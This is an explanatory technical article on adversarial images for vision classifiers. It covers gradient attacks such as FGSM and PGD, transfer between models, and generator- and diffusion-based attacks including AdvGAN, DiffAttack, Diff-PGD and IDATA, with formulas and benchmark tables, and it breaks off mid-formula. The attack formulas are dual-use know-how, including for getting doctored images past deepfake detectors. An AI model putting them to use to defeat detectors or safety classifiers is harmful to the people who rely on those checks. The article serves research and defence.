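# Adversarial images made by generative AI: how they work, what they are used for, and how vision models can withstand them

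## What is an adversarial image, and what do generative models add?

An adversarial image is an image made so that a computer vision model misreads it while a person still sees plainly what it shows. *When Images Fool AI Models*, in Communications of the ACM, gives two stock examples: a model mistakes a panda for a gibbon after someone adds a particular pattern of noise to the picture, and a model no longer recognises a stop sign after someone puts black and white stickers on it. The problem predates modern image recognition. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early cases to 1988 and to spam filters in 2004, and credits two research groups with independently finding, in 2013, an effective way to compute such inputs for neural networks.

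For years, nearly all adversarial images were photographs with a small, calculated change to the pixels. Generative models, which produce images instead of classifying them, let an attacker change what a picture contains or generate an entirely new one. This section explains the older method first because the newer ones reuse most of its parts.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a model that assigns an image to one of a set of categories. It takes the image as a list of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels high and 224 wide has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all, which programmers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. The classifier passes these numbers through layers of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear functions, using parameters (or weights) learned in training, to compute one score per category. It then converts the scores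 to probabilities and outputs the category with the highest probability.

Training a classifier requires a measure of how wrong its answer is, called the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct category. A probability of 0.9 results in a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 results in a loss of about 4.6. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Each slope is how fast the loss would rise if that number went up a little.

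During training, the computer calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, calculates the gradient with respect to the image, and changes the pixel values to raise the loss. Backpropagation computes both gradients, so this kind of attack takes little computation.

### Two ways of using the gradient

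The perturbation budget, usually written ε (epsilon), is the largest change an attack may make to an image's pixels. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the panda with a gibbon. Most commonly, the budget is a bound on the ℓ∞ norm, which means that no single colour value may change by more than ε. For example, a budget of 4/255 allows each value to move by up to four of the 255 steps between its minimum and maximum. Other budgets limit the overall size of the change (ℓ2) or the number of values that change (ℓ0).

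Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which spends the whole budget in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original image, y its correct label, θ the classifier's parameters, L the loss and ∇ₓ L the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function reduces each component of the gradient to +1 or −1, so every value in the image moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. In their demonstration on the GoogLeNet network, an ε of 0.007, roughly the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label the network assigned.

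One step follows the slope at the starting point, and the slope may change along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps and computes the gradient afresh each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the centre of their study. In the notation above, one step is:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

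The step size α is smaller than ε. Π is the projection, which takes any value that differs from the original by more than ε and reduces the difference to ε. The attack can start from the photograph or from a random point within the budget.

The starting point of a PGD attack seems to have little effect on the loss it reaches, even though a neural network's loss surface is irregular. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, and the runs ended at different images but with nearly the same loss. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and they proposed testing classifiers against PGD. They also acknowledged that there might be isolated points with much higher loss that such a search would not find.

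### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier can show the mechanism with simple arithmetic. Suppose it multiplies each of the 150,528 values by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a score, and outputs "dog" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative. The weights have an average absolute size of 0.001. A photograph of a dog scores +2, which under the usual conversion means a probability of about 88 per cent for "dog".

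For this classifier the slope of the score at each pixel value is simply the weight. The attacker lowers every value whose weight is positive and raises every value whose weight is negative, each by 4/255, or about 0.0157. (A few values already at 0 or 1 cannot move further, and the sum ignores them.) Each change contributes the budget times the size of the weight, and all the contributions point the same way:

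150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255 ≈ 2.4

The score drops from +2 to about −0.4 and the answer becomes "cat", although no value has changed by more than 1.6 per cent of its range.

The direction of each change matters far more than its size. If the attacker chose each direction at random instead of using the weights, the contributions would mostly cancel, and with weights all of size 0.001 the score would typically shift by about 0.006. The number of inputs also matters. A 32 by 32 image has only 3,072 values, so with weights of the same size, the same budget moves the score by at most 0.05. Goodfellow and colleagues gave this linear explanation. For n inputs with average absolute weight m, the score can move by ε × m × n, while the largest change to any one input stays at ε. They checked it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6 per cent on clean digits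 to 99 per cent after FGSM with a budget of 0.25, which is large but leaves such high-contrast digits readable.

They then argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly around a given image. This can be tested because many networks divide the space of possible images into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version usually lie in different regions, and that the path between them crosses more region boundaries than a path in a random direction does. This weakens the argument. The arithmetic still explains how thousands of tiny changes can combine, but it does not fully explain why real networks fail. NIST mentions another possible cause, which is that models rely on image features that predict the label but do not match human perception.

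### What the attacker knows

Both formulas need the gradient, and computing it requires access to the model's internals. An attack with full access is a white-box attack. Few real attackers have such access, but NIST explains that studying white-box attacks shows how a system holds up against the worst adversary. In a black-box attack the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

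An attacker who can submit images to a model can use its outputs to craft an adversarial image. Some methods estimate the gradient from the model's confidence scores, while others need only the predicted label. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

An attacker who cannot query the target can use a surrogate model, which stands in for the target and which the attacker can inspect. The attacker runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and sends the resulting image to the target. This often works because images made to fool one model tend to fool others too, which is called transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses the strict version of this setting, in which the attacker has one or more surrogates and does not query the target while preparing the images.

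The standard measure for these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of attempted adversarial images that the target misclassifies. Any wrong label counts as a success in an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack must produce the label the attacker chose. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested more than a hundred transfer methods on 1,000 images under common conditions. For the untargeted attacks below, they used a budget of 16/255 and a ResNet-50 network as the surrogate. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like ResNet-50, while ViT is a vision transformer, which has a quite different structure.

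| Attack success rate (%), from Wang and colleagues | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 |
| FGSM repeated over ten steps | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 |
| Repeated, with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 |

Repeating the step makes the attack almost certain to succeed on the surrogate but less likely to succeed on other models, apparently because the extra steps fit the change to peculiarities of the surrogate. Momentum, which averages the direction over successive steps, reverses this decline. A more elaborate method called GRA, using the same surrogate, reached success rates of 84.6 per cent on VGG-16 and 46.3 per cent on ViT. These rates include images that the target would have misread without an attack, so they mean little without the target's ordinary error rate for comparison.

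A low transfer rate is also weak evidence of safety. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested 60 detectors, which are models that judge whether a picture is genuine or synthetic. For each attack, it tried every pairing of surrogate and target, 3,540 in all. Success depended on the combination of surrogate, attack and target. For one attack, sharing the same underlying network helped most, while for another, sharing training data mattered more. A detector that resisted images from one surrogate could fail on images from another, so keeping a model's details secret did not establish that it was robust.

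### How generative models make images

A generative model learns from a collection of images to produce new ones like them. Two families matter for adversarial images.

*Generative Models for Security* (Bauer and Bindschaedler, 2021) describes the older one, the generative adversarial network (GAN), as two networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. Each improves by using the other's output. The "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest, not to adversarial images. After training, only the generator is needed to make images. Its input is called the latent, the compact set of numbers from which a generative model produces an image. A small change to the latent gives a slightly different picture, perhaps the same face with another expression, whereas a small change to the pixels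 only adds a little noise to the same picture. Some GANs also accept a label, so a user can ask for a particular digit, such as a 3 or a 7.

Diffusion models, the newer family, make an image by removing noise step by step. Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024), in *Deceptive Diffusion*, restate the basic scheme, which Ho, Jain and Abbeel published in 2020. Training begins by spoiling real images to varying degrees. A clean image x₀ at noise level t becomes:

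xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · eps

Here eps is random noise of the same size as the image (a different quantity from the budget ε). ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as t grows. At ᾱₜ = 0.25, for example, the picture has a weight of 0.5 in the mixture and the noise has a weight of 0.87. A network takes the mixture and t as input and learns to predict the noise. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true noise.

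To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards. Each denoising step is:

xₜ₋₁ = (1/√αₜ) · ( xₜ − ((1 − αₜ)/√(1 − ᾱₜ)) · eps_θ(xₜ, t) ) + σₜ · z

In this formula, eps_θ is the network's prediction of the noise, αₜ is a number just below 1 that sets how much noise belongs to step t, and ᾱₜ is the product of the α values up to that step. The step subtracts a fraction of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and adds a little fresh noise z, scaled by σₜ. The last step produces the finished image.

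Because the image takes shape over many steps, there are many places to intervene. Guidance is an extra term that steers each denoising step towards a chosen property, such as the category "dog" or a wrong answer from a classifier. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) define two more common terms in their survey, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*. Latent diffusion runs the process on a compressed version of the image instead of its pixels. DDIM inversion runs the process in reverse on an existing photograph to find the latent from which the model would produce that photograph. An attacker can then alter the latent and generate a new image. The survey lists eighteen papers that use diffusion models to attack image classifiers. Some attacks train a diffusion model for the purpose, while others use an existing model unchanged and alter its latents or guide its steps.

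### What changes when the attacker has a generator

A pixel budget limits what the attacker can change, and it also ensures that the image's original label still applies. If no colour value has changed by more than 4/255, a picture of a panda still shows a panda, and nobody has to check. But the budget only roughly measures whether two images look the same to a person. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values, some of them by a lot, without changing the content. As Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, defending a model against small changes to all of an image's pixels does not defend it against small rotations.

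Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that the budget assumed in much of the research on defences matched no actual security problem. They give the example of someone who streams a pay-per-view boxing match illegally and has to get past software that recognises the footage. The viewers want the stream to get through and will put up with cropping or an added border, so the altered video has to preserve the fight but can look different from the original. Gilmer and colleagues arrange such cases by how much freedom the attacker has. In the strictest setting, the altered image must be indistinguishable from the original. Looser settings require only that the content survives, that the input looks unsuspicious, or that it shows a required subject, such as a cat. In the loosest, the attacker may submit anything.

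Generative models made the looser settings practical. By searching over latents or guiding the denoising, an attacker can change an object's colour, texture or surroundings without editing pixels directly. The attacker can also do without a photograph. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, imagine someone who manufactures a new stop sign instead of putting stickers on an old one. Its lettering and size may differ from those of any existing sign, as long as people take it for a stop sign. Song and colleagues generated images from scratch with a GAN, and Beerens and colleagues later did so with a diffusion model, producing misread digits that correspond to no image in the training data. A defence that guarantees correct answers within ε of known photographs does not cover such images, because there is no photograph to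 measure from.

### The condition that remains

An unrestricted adversarial image is an adversarial image with no pixel budget, which only has to look natural and keep its true meaning. Song and colleagues formally define these as the images that look realistic to people and for which o(x) ≠ f(x), where o(x) is the label people give image x and f(x) is the classifier's label. Images made within a pixel budget are a subset. Read literally, the definition also includes any ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong. An attack differs in that someone deliberately looked for the error, and Gilmer and colleagues include that intention in their definition.

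Whether an attack has succeeded depends on o(x), which only people can supply. If a user asks a generator for a dog and steers it towards a picture that a classifier will call a cat, the generator may well draw something catlike. The classifier is then right and the attack has failed, but an automatic count would record a success. Song and colleagues therefore showed each image to five paid workers and used the majority's label. Brown and colleagues proposed a stricter rule for a public contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles. An attack would count only if every human judge agreed on what the picture showed and the model gave the other answer with high confidence. A picture that only three of five judges call a bird could count under the first rule but not the second. Such differences make attack success rates from different papers hard to compare, even when the models and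 datasets are the same.

Some researchers also require that people rate the altered image as about as genuine as an unaltered one. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six published attacks against that standard, three that recolour photographs and three that use diffusion models. Their 346 participants rated pictures from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The averages for real and altered pictures would have counted as equivalent if they differed by no more than 0.2. Real pictures averaged between 0.59 and 1.03, depending on the experiment, and altered ones between −1.69 and −0.52. All six attacks failed, including the diffusion-based ones, which the researchers had expected to do better.

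The result is strong evidence against the claim that such edits are invisible, though the test was a hard one for the attacks. Participants had just practised spotting edits, half of the pictures in the main study were altered, and the classifier under attack had been hardened against small perturbations, which may have forced cruder changes. Participants also rated only whether a picture had been altered, so the study does not show how often the edits preserved the content. This is doubtful for one of the diffusion attacks, whose outputs only vaguely resembled the originals. Visible editing would defeat an attack that has to get past a human inspector, but it would not matter to the boxing pirate. In both cases, people must still agree on what the picture shows.

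In *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good*, Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues (2024) call adversarial attacks neutral tools whose effect depends on context and intent. Someone who wants a doctored picture to pass a fake-image detector can perturb it until it does. The detector's developers can run the same attack first to find the weakness. A person who objects to face recognition can also perturb their own photographs so that the system fails on them.

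## How does a generative model alter a real photograph so that a classifier misreads it?

Researchers use generative models to alter photographs in three main ways. They train a network to output a perturbation for any photograph, convert the photograph to a diffusion latent and change the latent, or use a diffusion model inside projected gradient descent (PGD) to keep the image close to natural photographs. The methods differ in the access an attacker needs, in what a viewer might notice, and most of all in computing time, which ranges from under a millisecond to half a minute per image.

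### Training a network to produce perturbations

FGSM and PGD need a new gradient calculation for every photograph. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, trained a network to replace that calculation. Their system, AdvGAN, has a generator G that takes a photograph x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The altered image, x + G(x), goes both to the classifier under attack and to a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an image is unaltered. The combined loss for a targeted attack is:

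L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

L_adv = E[ ℓ(x + G(x), t) ]

L_GAN = E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(x + G(x))) ]

L_hinge = E[ max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c) ]

E is the average over the training photographs, and α and β are weights. L_adv is the classifier's loss ℓ for the wrong label t that the attacker wants, so it falls as the classifier gets closer to choosing that label. L_GAN falls as the discriminator classifies more altered images as real. L_hinge is zero until the overall size of the perturbation passes a limit c, and then grows with the excess. Training adjusts the generator to lower L and the discriminator to raise it.

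Once trained, a generator can alter a new photograph in a single pass. Xiao and colleagues made 1,000 adversarial images in under 0.01 seconds, against 0.06 seconds for FGSM and more than three hours for an attack that optimises each image separately. These times exclude training. If training took ten hours, the generator would save time overall after about 3,300 images compared with the slow attack, but only after at least 600 million compared with FGSM. Speed is therefore a reason to choose a trained generator over the slow attack, but hardly a reason to choose it over FGSM.

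The attacker needs the classifier's gradients while training the generator but no access to the classifier afterwards, a setting Xiao and colleagues call semi-white-box. When they could only query a classifier, they trained a local copy to reproduce its outputs and attacked the copy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten categories, attacks using a copy trained only on ordinary images succeeded against a ResNet 10.3 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 78.5 per cent when they kept querying the ResNet with the generator's latest images and retraining the copy on the outputs.

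Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, used a simpler design with no discriminator. They scaled down the generated perturbation if it exceeded the perturbation budget, and the loss depended only on the classifier's output. The generator took 0.28 milliseconds per image to attack Inception-v3. With a budget of 10/255, it changed Inception-v3's label for 98.3 per cent of images and VGG-16's label for 80.8 per cent.

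The two papers report opposite effects from using a discriminator. Removing it lowered AdvGAN's success rate on handwritten digits from 98.3 to 91.1 per cent, but Poursaeed and colleagues got worse results when they added one while training a single pattern for use on every photograph. It is also unclear whether the discriminator makes the images look more natural. Xiao and colleagues showed paid workers 100 pairs of original and altered photographs, and the workers picked the altered one as more realistic 49.4 per cent of the time, about what guessing would give. But no colour value in those photographs had changed by more than 0.01, less than three of the 255 steps, and people would struggle to see a change that small whatever method produced it.

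Both systems add a faint pattern over the whole picture, as PGD does. How well a pattern made for one model fools another depends heavily on how similar the models are. Poursaeed and colleagues' single pattern for VGG-16 changed 89.6 per cent of labels on the closely related VGG-19 but only 52.2 per cent on ResNet-152. A pattern trained on ResNet-152 changed 31.9 per cent on VGG-16.

### Converting a photograph to a latent

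A diffusion model offers a different route: the attacker uses DDIM inversion to find a photograph's latent and then alters it. The sampling formula in the previous section cannot simply run in reverse, since it adds fresh random noise at every step and one latent can lead to many pictures. DDIM, an alternative sampler, leaves out the random term:

x̂₀ = ( xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · eps_θ(xₜ, t) ) / √ᾱₜ

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁) · eps_θ(xₜ, t)

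The first line subtracts the predicted noise to estimate the clean image. The second mixes that estimate with the same predicted noise, at a slightly lower noise level. The same latent now always gives the same picture. Inversion mixes at a slightly higher noise level instead:

xₜ₊₁ = √ᾱₜ₊₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₊₁) · eps_θ(xₜ, t)

Repeating this step, starting from the photograph, produces the latent. The reversal is only approximate because the outward step uses the noise predicted at xₜ, while the return step uses the noise predicted at xₜ₊₁. For example, if a single value is 0.800, ᾱ falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and the predicted noise is 0.5, the outward step gives 0.829. If the network predicts 0.5 again at that point, the return step gives exactly 0.800, but if it predicts 0.52, the result is 0.797. Such errors can build up over many steps.

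### Searching for a latent that the classifier misreads

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, built an attack called DiffAttack on this inversion. (Kang and colleagues gave the same name to a separate attack on models that clean images before classifying them.) It uses Stable Diffusion, an openly available model that generates pictures from text. The attacker inverts the photograph for a few steps, denoises the latent into a picture, and shows the picture to a surrogate classifier. The gradient then passes back through the classifier and the denoising steps to the latent, which the attacker adjusts. Thirty rounds of this minimise:

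L = α · L_attack + β · L_transfer + γ · L_structure

L_attack is the negative of the surrogate's cross-entropy loss for the correct label, so lowering it increases the surrogate's error. The other terms use attention maps, which are tables of numbers inside Stable Diffusion. Its cross-attention maps measure how strongly each part of the picture relates to each word of the caption. For a photograph captioned "dog", the map for that word has its highest values over the dog. L_transfer is the variance of that map, and lowering it spreads the attention evenly, which breaks the link between the word and the animal. Chen and colleagues reasoned that a model able to find the dog is in effect another recogniser, so an edit that disrupts it may also disrupt other classifiers. The term made little difference in practice, raising the share of images that other models misread from 33.5 to 34.6 per cent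 with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

L_structure helps preserve the photograph's content. It is the squared difference between the self-attention maps for the altered latent and those for an untouched copy. These maps measure how parts of the picture relate to one another, which captures layout and shape. As a further safeguard, the method inverts the photograph for only five of the sampler's 20 steps, because early denoising steps fix the layout and later ones fill in detail. Chen and colleagues measured the effect with FID, a statistic that compares a set of pictures with real photographs and is lower when they are more alike. Unaltered photographs scored 57.8. Without the other safeguards, inverting for ten steps gave 97.9 and inverting for five gave 66.7. The full method scored 62.3.

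The resulting changes follow objects and textures instead of looking like grain, but some pictures came out badly distorted, and the attack damaged the lettering on a hot-air balloon. *AdvDiffuser* (2023) describes earlier attacks on latents as visibly distorting what the original showed. FID, an automated measure of image quality, does not involve human judges, and in Fazlija and colleagues' study diffusion-based edits did not pass as real.

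DiffAttack requires full access to a surrogate and to Stable Diffusion, but no access to the target. On one graphics card, it took 29.9 seconds and about 14 gigabytes of memory to alter an image, compared with 0.2 seconds and 0.3 gigabytes for the momentum version of repeated FGSM. Much of DiffAttack's memory holds intermediate values from the denoising steps, which backpropagation needs to compute the gradient.

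In *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (NeurIPS 2023), Chen, Li and colleagues presented a related method, ACA. They argued that earlier unrestricted attacks were weaker because they kept pictures realistic by changing only features chosen in advance, such as colour. ACA searches the latents of a trained diffusion model, so it can change several aspects of the content together. The team reported that it beat earlier attacks by an average of 13.3 to 50.4 per cent on ordinary models. Changing more of the content also lets the picture drift further from its original meaning, which *SCA* (2024) tries to prevent by controlling the meaning throughout generation.

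### Running PGD through a denoiser

The search can also stay in the pixels. Xue, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability*, changed one part of PGD and called the result Diff-PGD. In ordinary PGD the classifier sees the current image xₜ. In Diff-PGD it sees a version that a diffusion model has cleaned:

x̃ₜ = Denoise( AddNoise(xₜ, K), K )

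xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x̃ₜ, y)) )

Here t counts rounds of the attack, η is the step size and K is the number of diffusion steps. Each round adds K steps' worth of noise to the image, removes it, and classifies the result. The gradient passes back through the denoiser to the pixels, and Π keeps the image within its budget as before. A change that the denoiser would remove cannot raise the loss, so the search moves towards changes that survive denoising, which tend to resemble the contents of natural photographs.

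The attack produces the last xₜ, which stays within the pixel budget and looks somewhat noisy, and a cleaned version of it, which looks more natural. Xue and colleagues used a budget of 16/255, ten rounds and a K of 3 out of 50 steps. In their examples, ordinary PGD left visible grain, while the cleaned images had smoother changes that followed the photograph's local detail. A variant confines the changes to a chosen region and blends that region into the rest of the picture.

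Diff-PGD needs the gradients of the target or a surrogate, plus a diffusion model trained on similar images. Both of its outputs, a noisier image and a cleaned one, transferred from ResNet-50 to four other networks better than PGD images did. This evidence is limited because all four were ResNets or wide ResNets, and plain PGD is a weak baseline for transfer. The difference was larger when a diffusion model cleaned the images before a ResNet-50 classified them. PGD's success rate was then 35 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for Diff-PGD's noisier output and 72 per cent for its cleaned one. Diff-PGD had an advantage in this test because it had optimised its images to survive much the same treatment.

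The gradient through the denoiser takes the most computation. Xue and colleagues also tried treating the denoiser's derivative as a constant, which let them use the gradient at the cleaned image for the original pixels too. This halved the running time and cut memory use by three quarters, and the success rate stayed high.

### Deeper changes with less memory

Memory limits how far into the denoising process an attack can reach. IDATA, which Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, introduced in August 2026, removes most of that limit. It keeps two copies of the latent, x and y, and uses each to update the other. In simplified form, with a and b as fixed numbers for the step:

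x′ = a · x + b · eps_θ(y)

y′ = a · y + b · eps_θ(x′)

The earlier values x and y follow exactly from x′ and y′. The noise term in the second line depends only on x′, so subtracting it and dividing by a gives y. The first line then gives x in the same way. Backpropagation can therefore recalculate each earlier state as needed instead of storing them all. This cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes, slightly less than DiffAttack uses, while backpropagating through 20 of the 50 steps.

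IDATA also uses a wavelet transform to split the latent into coarse structure and fine detail, and it alters only the coarse part. Its loss includes LPIPS, a measure of visual difference calculated by a neural network, to keep the result close to the photograph.

Pan and colleagues tested IDATA on 1,000 photographs and eleven classifiers: five convolutional networks, four transformers and two Mixers, which use neither convolution nor attention. The table gives the average share of images that the other ten models misread when the attacker used the surrogate on the left. PI-FGSM is a pixel attack. Without an attack, the models misread about 11 per cent of the photographs.

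| Misread by other models (%), from Pan and colleagues | PI-FGSM | DiffAttack | ACA | IDATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 48.7 | 60.9 | 60.5 | 62.7 |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 32.6 | 34.6 | 36.7 | 37.6 |
| Swin-B (transformer) | 55.1 | 61.2 | 64.2 | 65.0 |
| Mixer-B | 25.4 | 53.1 | 55.2 | 56.6 |

The Inception-v3 averages differ from the published ones, which mistakenly include the surrogate itself and so come out about five points higher.

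IDATA has the highest rate in every row, but it leads ACA by only about one or two points, and another sample of photographs might change the order. The two methods differ more clearly in how much they change a photograph's appearance. ACA's LPIPS scores were between 0.378 and 0.390, while those of IDATA and DiffAttack stayed below 0.14. IDATA's advantage here is partly expected, because its loss includes LPIPS.

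Pan and colleagues reported memory savings but no running times. IDATA runs 20 rounds of 20 denoising steps, calls the noise-predicting network twice at each step, and then has to recalculate the earlier states. DiffAttack runs 30 rounds of five steps, so there is no reason to expect IDATA to be faster.

### Do changes of content transfer better than pixel noise?

Classifiers trained on similar photographs probably learn to use many of the same visible features, such as the shape of an ear or the texture of fur, while their responses to fine pixel patterns depend more on the weights each one happened to learn. An edit that weakens a shared feature should therefore affect many models, while noise fitted to one model's gradient may affect only that model.

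In the most direct test, Chen and colleagues removed the diffusion model from DiffAttack and optimised the pixels instead, with a budget of 16/255 and the same number of rounds. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and L_transfer left out, other models misread 25.5 per cent of the pixel-attacked images and 33.5 per cent of those made with the diffusion model. The gain came almost entirely from models built differently from the surrogate. The two versions were within two percentage points of each other on the convolutional networks ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2, but on the Swin transformer the rate rose from 12.4 per cent with the pixel attack to 25.6 per cent with the diffusion model. This fits the explanation, since networks with similar designs may also share some of their sensitivity to noise.

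Better pixel attacks can transfer as well as diffusion attacks, however. In the same setting, repeated FGSM with momentum reached 39.4 per cent. Chen and colleagues compared DiffAttack with single pixel attacks on nine surrogates. DiffAttack transferred best from six, though by half a point or less in two cases, and lost on the other three. A combination of three pixel techniques did better still. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, it reached 73.8 per cent, against 61.8 for DiffAttack, but its images were much further from natural photographs by FID. Without its structural safeguards, DiffAttack reached 74.5 per cent with an FID nearly as poor, so the two approaches transferred about equally well at similar image quality.

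The pixel attack chosen for comparison also affects how impressive IDATA looks. With Mixer-B as the surrogate, Pan and colleagues recorded a rate of 25.4 per cent for PI-FGSM, whereas Chen and colleagues had recorded 52.7 per cent. Both teams used a standard set of 1,000 photographs and the same eleven types of network, with identical error rates on unaltered images. Using the higher figure cuts IDATA's lead over PI-FGSM from 31 percentage points to four. Pan and colleagues also left S²I-FGSM out of their comparison, although it was the pixel attack that came closest to DiffAttack when ResNet-50 was the surrogate.

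Edits further removed from pixels do not reliably transfer better to other models. Chen and colleagues changed the caption's representation inside Stable Diffusion, which is more abstract than the latent. The pictures looked more natural, but other models misread only 19.9 per cent of them, against 34.6 per cent when the latent was changed. Pan and colleagues expected restricting IDATA to coarse structure to improve transfer, but in their test it lowered the average success rate from 67.3 to 65.0 per cent. It did make the images look closer to the originals, lowering LPIPS from 0.159 to 0.138.

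Content edits have a larger advantage when a defence cleans the image first. In Pan and colleagues' test with a diffusion-based cleaner, the success rate fell by 41.5 points for PI-FGSM, compared with 13.9 for DiffAttack and 6.8 for IDATA, which are both diffusion-based. A denoiser has already shaped the images from those two attacks, so a second one has less to remove.

An attack can also transfer well because its edits have changed the correct answer. Chen and colleagues tested NCF, an attack that recolours photographs, on bird species and car models. Other classifiers misread 82 to 85 per cent of the recoloured birds but only 58 to 60 per cent of the recoloured cars, although their error rates on the unaltered photographs were similar for the two sets. Colour helps distinguish many bird species, but repainting a car does not change its model. Some of the recoloured birds may have lost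 the markings that identified them, so a person who knew birds might have misread them too.

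## How does a generative model make a misread image without starting from a photograph?

An attacker without a photograph needs a generator that can make images of a requested category, and a way to find ones that the target classifier misreads. The earliest attacks searched a GAN's latent space. Newer ones steer a diffusion model while it removes noise, or give it an unusual prompt. With each method, people still have to check what the finished image shows.

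### Searching a GAN's latents

In 2018, Song and colleagues used a GAN whose generator g takes a label y along with the latent z, so that it draws a chosen category. An auxiliary classifier c, trained together with the generator, estimates which category a picture belongs to. To draw category y in a form that the target classifier f would read as a wrong category yₐ, they picked a random latent z⁰ and adjusted z to minimise:

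L = L_attack + λ₁ · L_near + λ₂ · L_label

L_attack = −log f(yₐ | g(z, y))

L_near = average over i of max( |zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − δ, 0 )

L_label = −log c(y | g(z, y))

L_attack falls as the target gives the wrong label a higher probability. L_near is zero as long as every number in the latent stays within a small distance δ of its starting value. Without L_near, the search might reach the same picture from every starting point. L_label falls as the auxiliary classifier gives a higher probability that the picture still shows y. This classifier is only a rough substitute for a person, and *AT-GAN* (2019) notes that a picture it classifies as y is not guaranteed to be realistic.

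Song and colleagues explained the attack by applying the linear argument to the numbers in the latent instead of the pixels.

They tested the attack on two classifiers of handwritten digits with certified defences. These defences came with proofs that attacks within a perturbation budget of 0.1 could succeed at most 35.0 per cent of the time on one classifier and 5.8 per cent on the other. The GAN attack produced 1,000 misread pictures of each digit, and paid workers recognised the intended digit in 86.6 per cent of the pictures for one classifier and 88.8 per cent for the other. The proofs still hold because they cover only small changes to known images. Recognition was lowest for the digit 1, at 48.3 and 57.3 per cent, perhaps because a small extra stroke can turn a 1 into something else.

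Adversarial training with PGD images did not stop the attack either. It succeeded between 84.2 and 91.1 per cent of the time on three networks trained this way, one each for digits, house numbers and faces. But the pictures transferred poorly to other classifiers. Song and colleagues took digits that had fooled one adversarially trained network, and whose labels people had confirmed, and tested them on a network of the same design with ordinary training, which misread only 4.9 per cent. The highest rate on any other classifier was 22.9 per cent, or 37.0 per cent when the attack also added a little pixel noise.

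*Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) found that standard adversarial training quickly defeated this attack, because the GAN stays fixed while the classifier adapts. This is compatible with the earlier finding if the 2019 test trained the classifier on images from the attack instead of PGD images. The paper's own attack adjusted the generator to the target, an early case of training a generator to produce adversarial images.

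A GAN turns the latent into a picture in one pass, so a small change to the latent can change the content abruptly. *AdvDiff* (Dai, Liang and Xiao, 2023) argued that this makes GANs likely to draw the wrong category. In its test, 20 people looked for digits that had changed identity, and marked 425 of 1,000 from the GAN attack and 102 of 1,000 from a diffusion attack. Song and colleagues' workers had rejected only about 15 per cent of GAN images in most tests, so the size of the gap between GAN and diffusion attacks probably depends on how well each team trained and tuned its GAN.

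### Steering each denoising step

With a diffusion model, an attacker can apply many small pushes instead of one large one. The attack builds on the guidance that ordinary users rely on to get the category they asked for. At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the label y and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

eps_y = eps_θ(xₜ, t) + w · ( eps_θ(xₜ, t, y) − eps_θ(xₜ, t) )

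A weight w above 1 makes the picture follow the label more strictly. Adversarial guidance then adds a term from the classifier under attack:

eps_adv = eps_y − s · √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ∇ log p(yₐ | xₜ)

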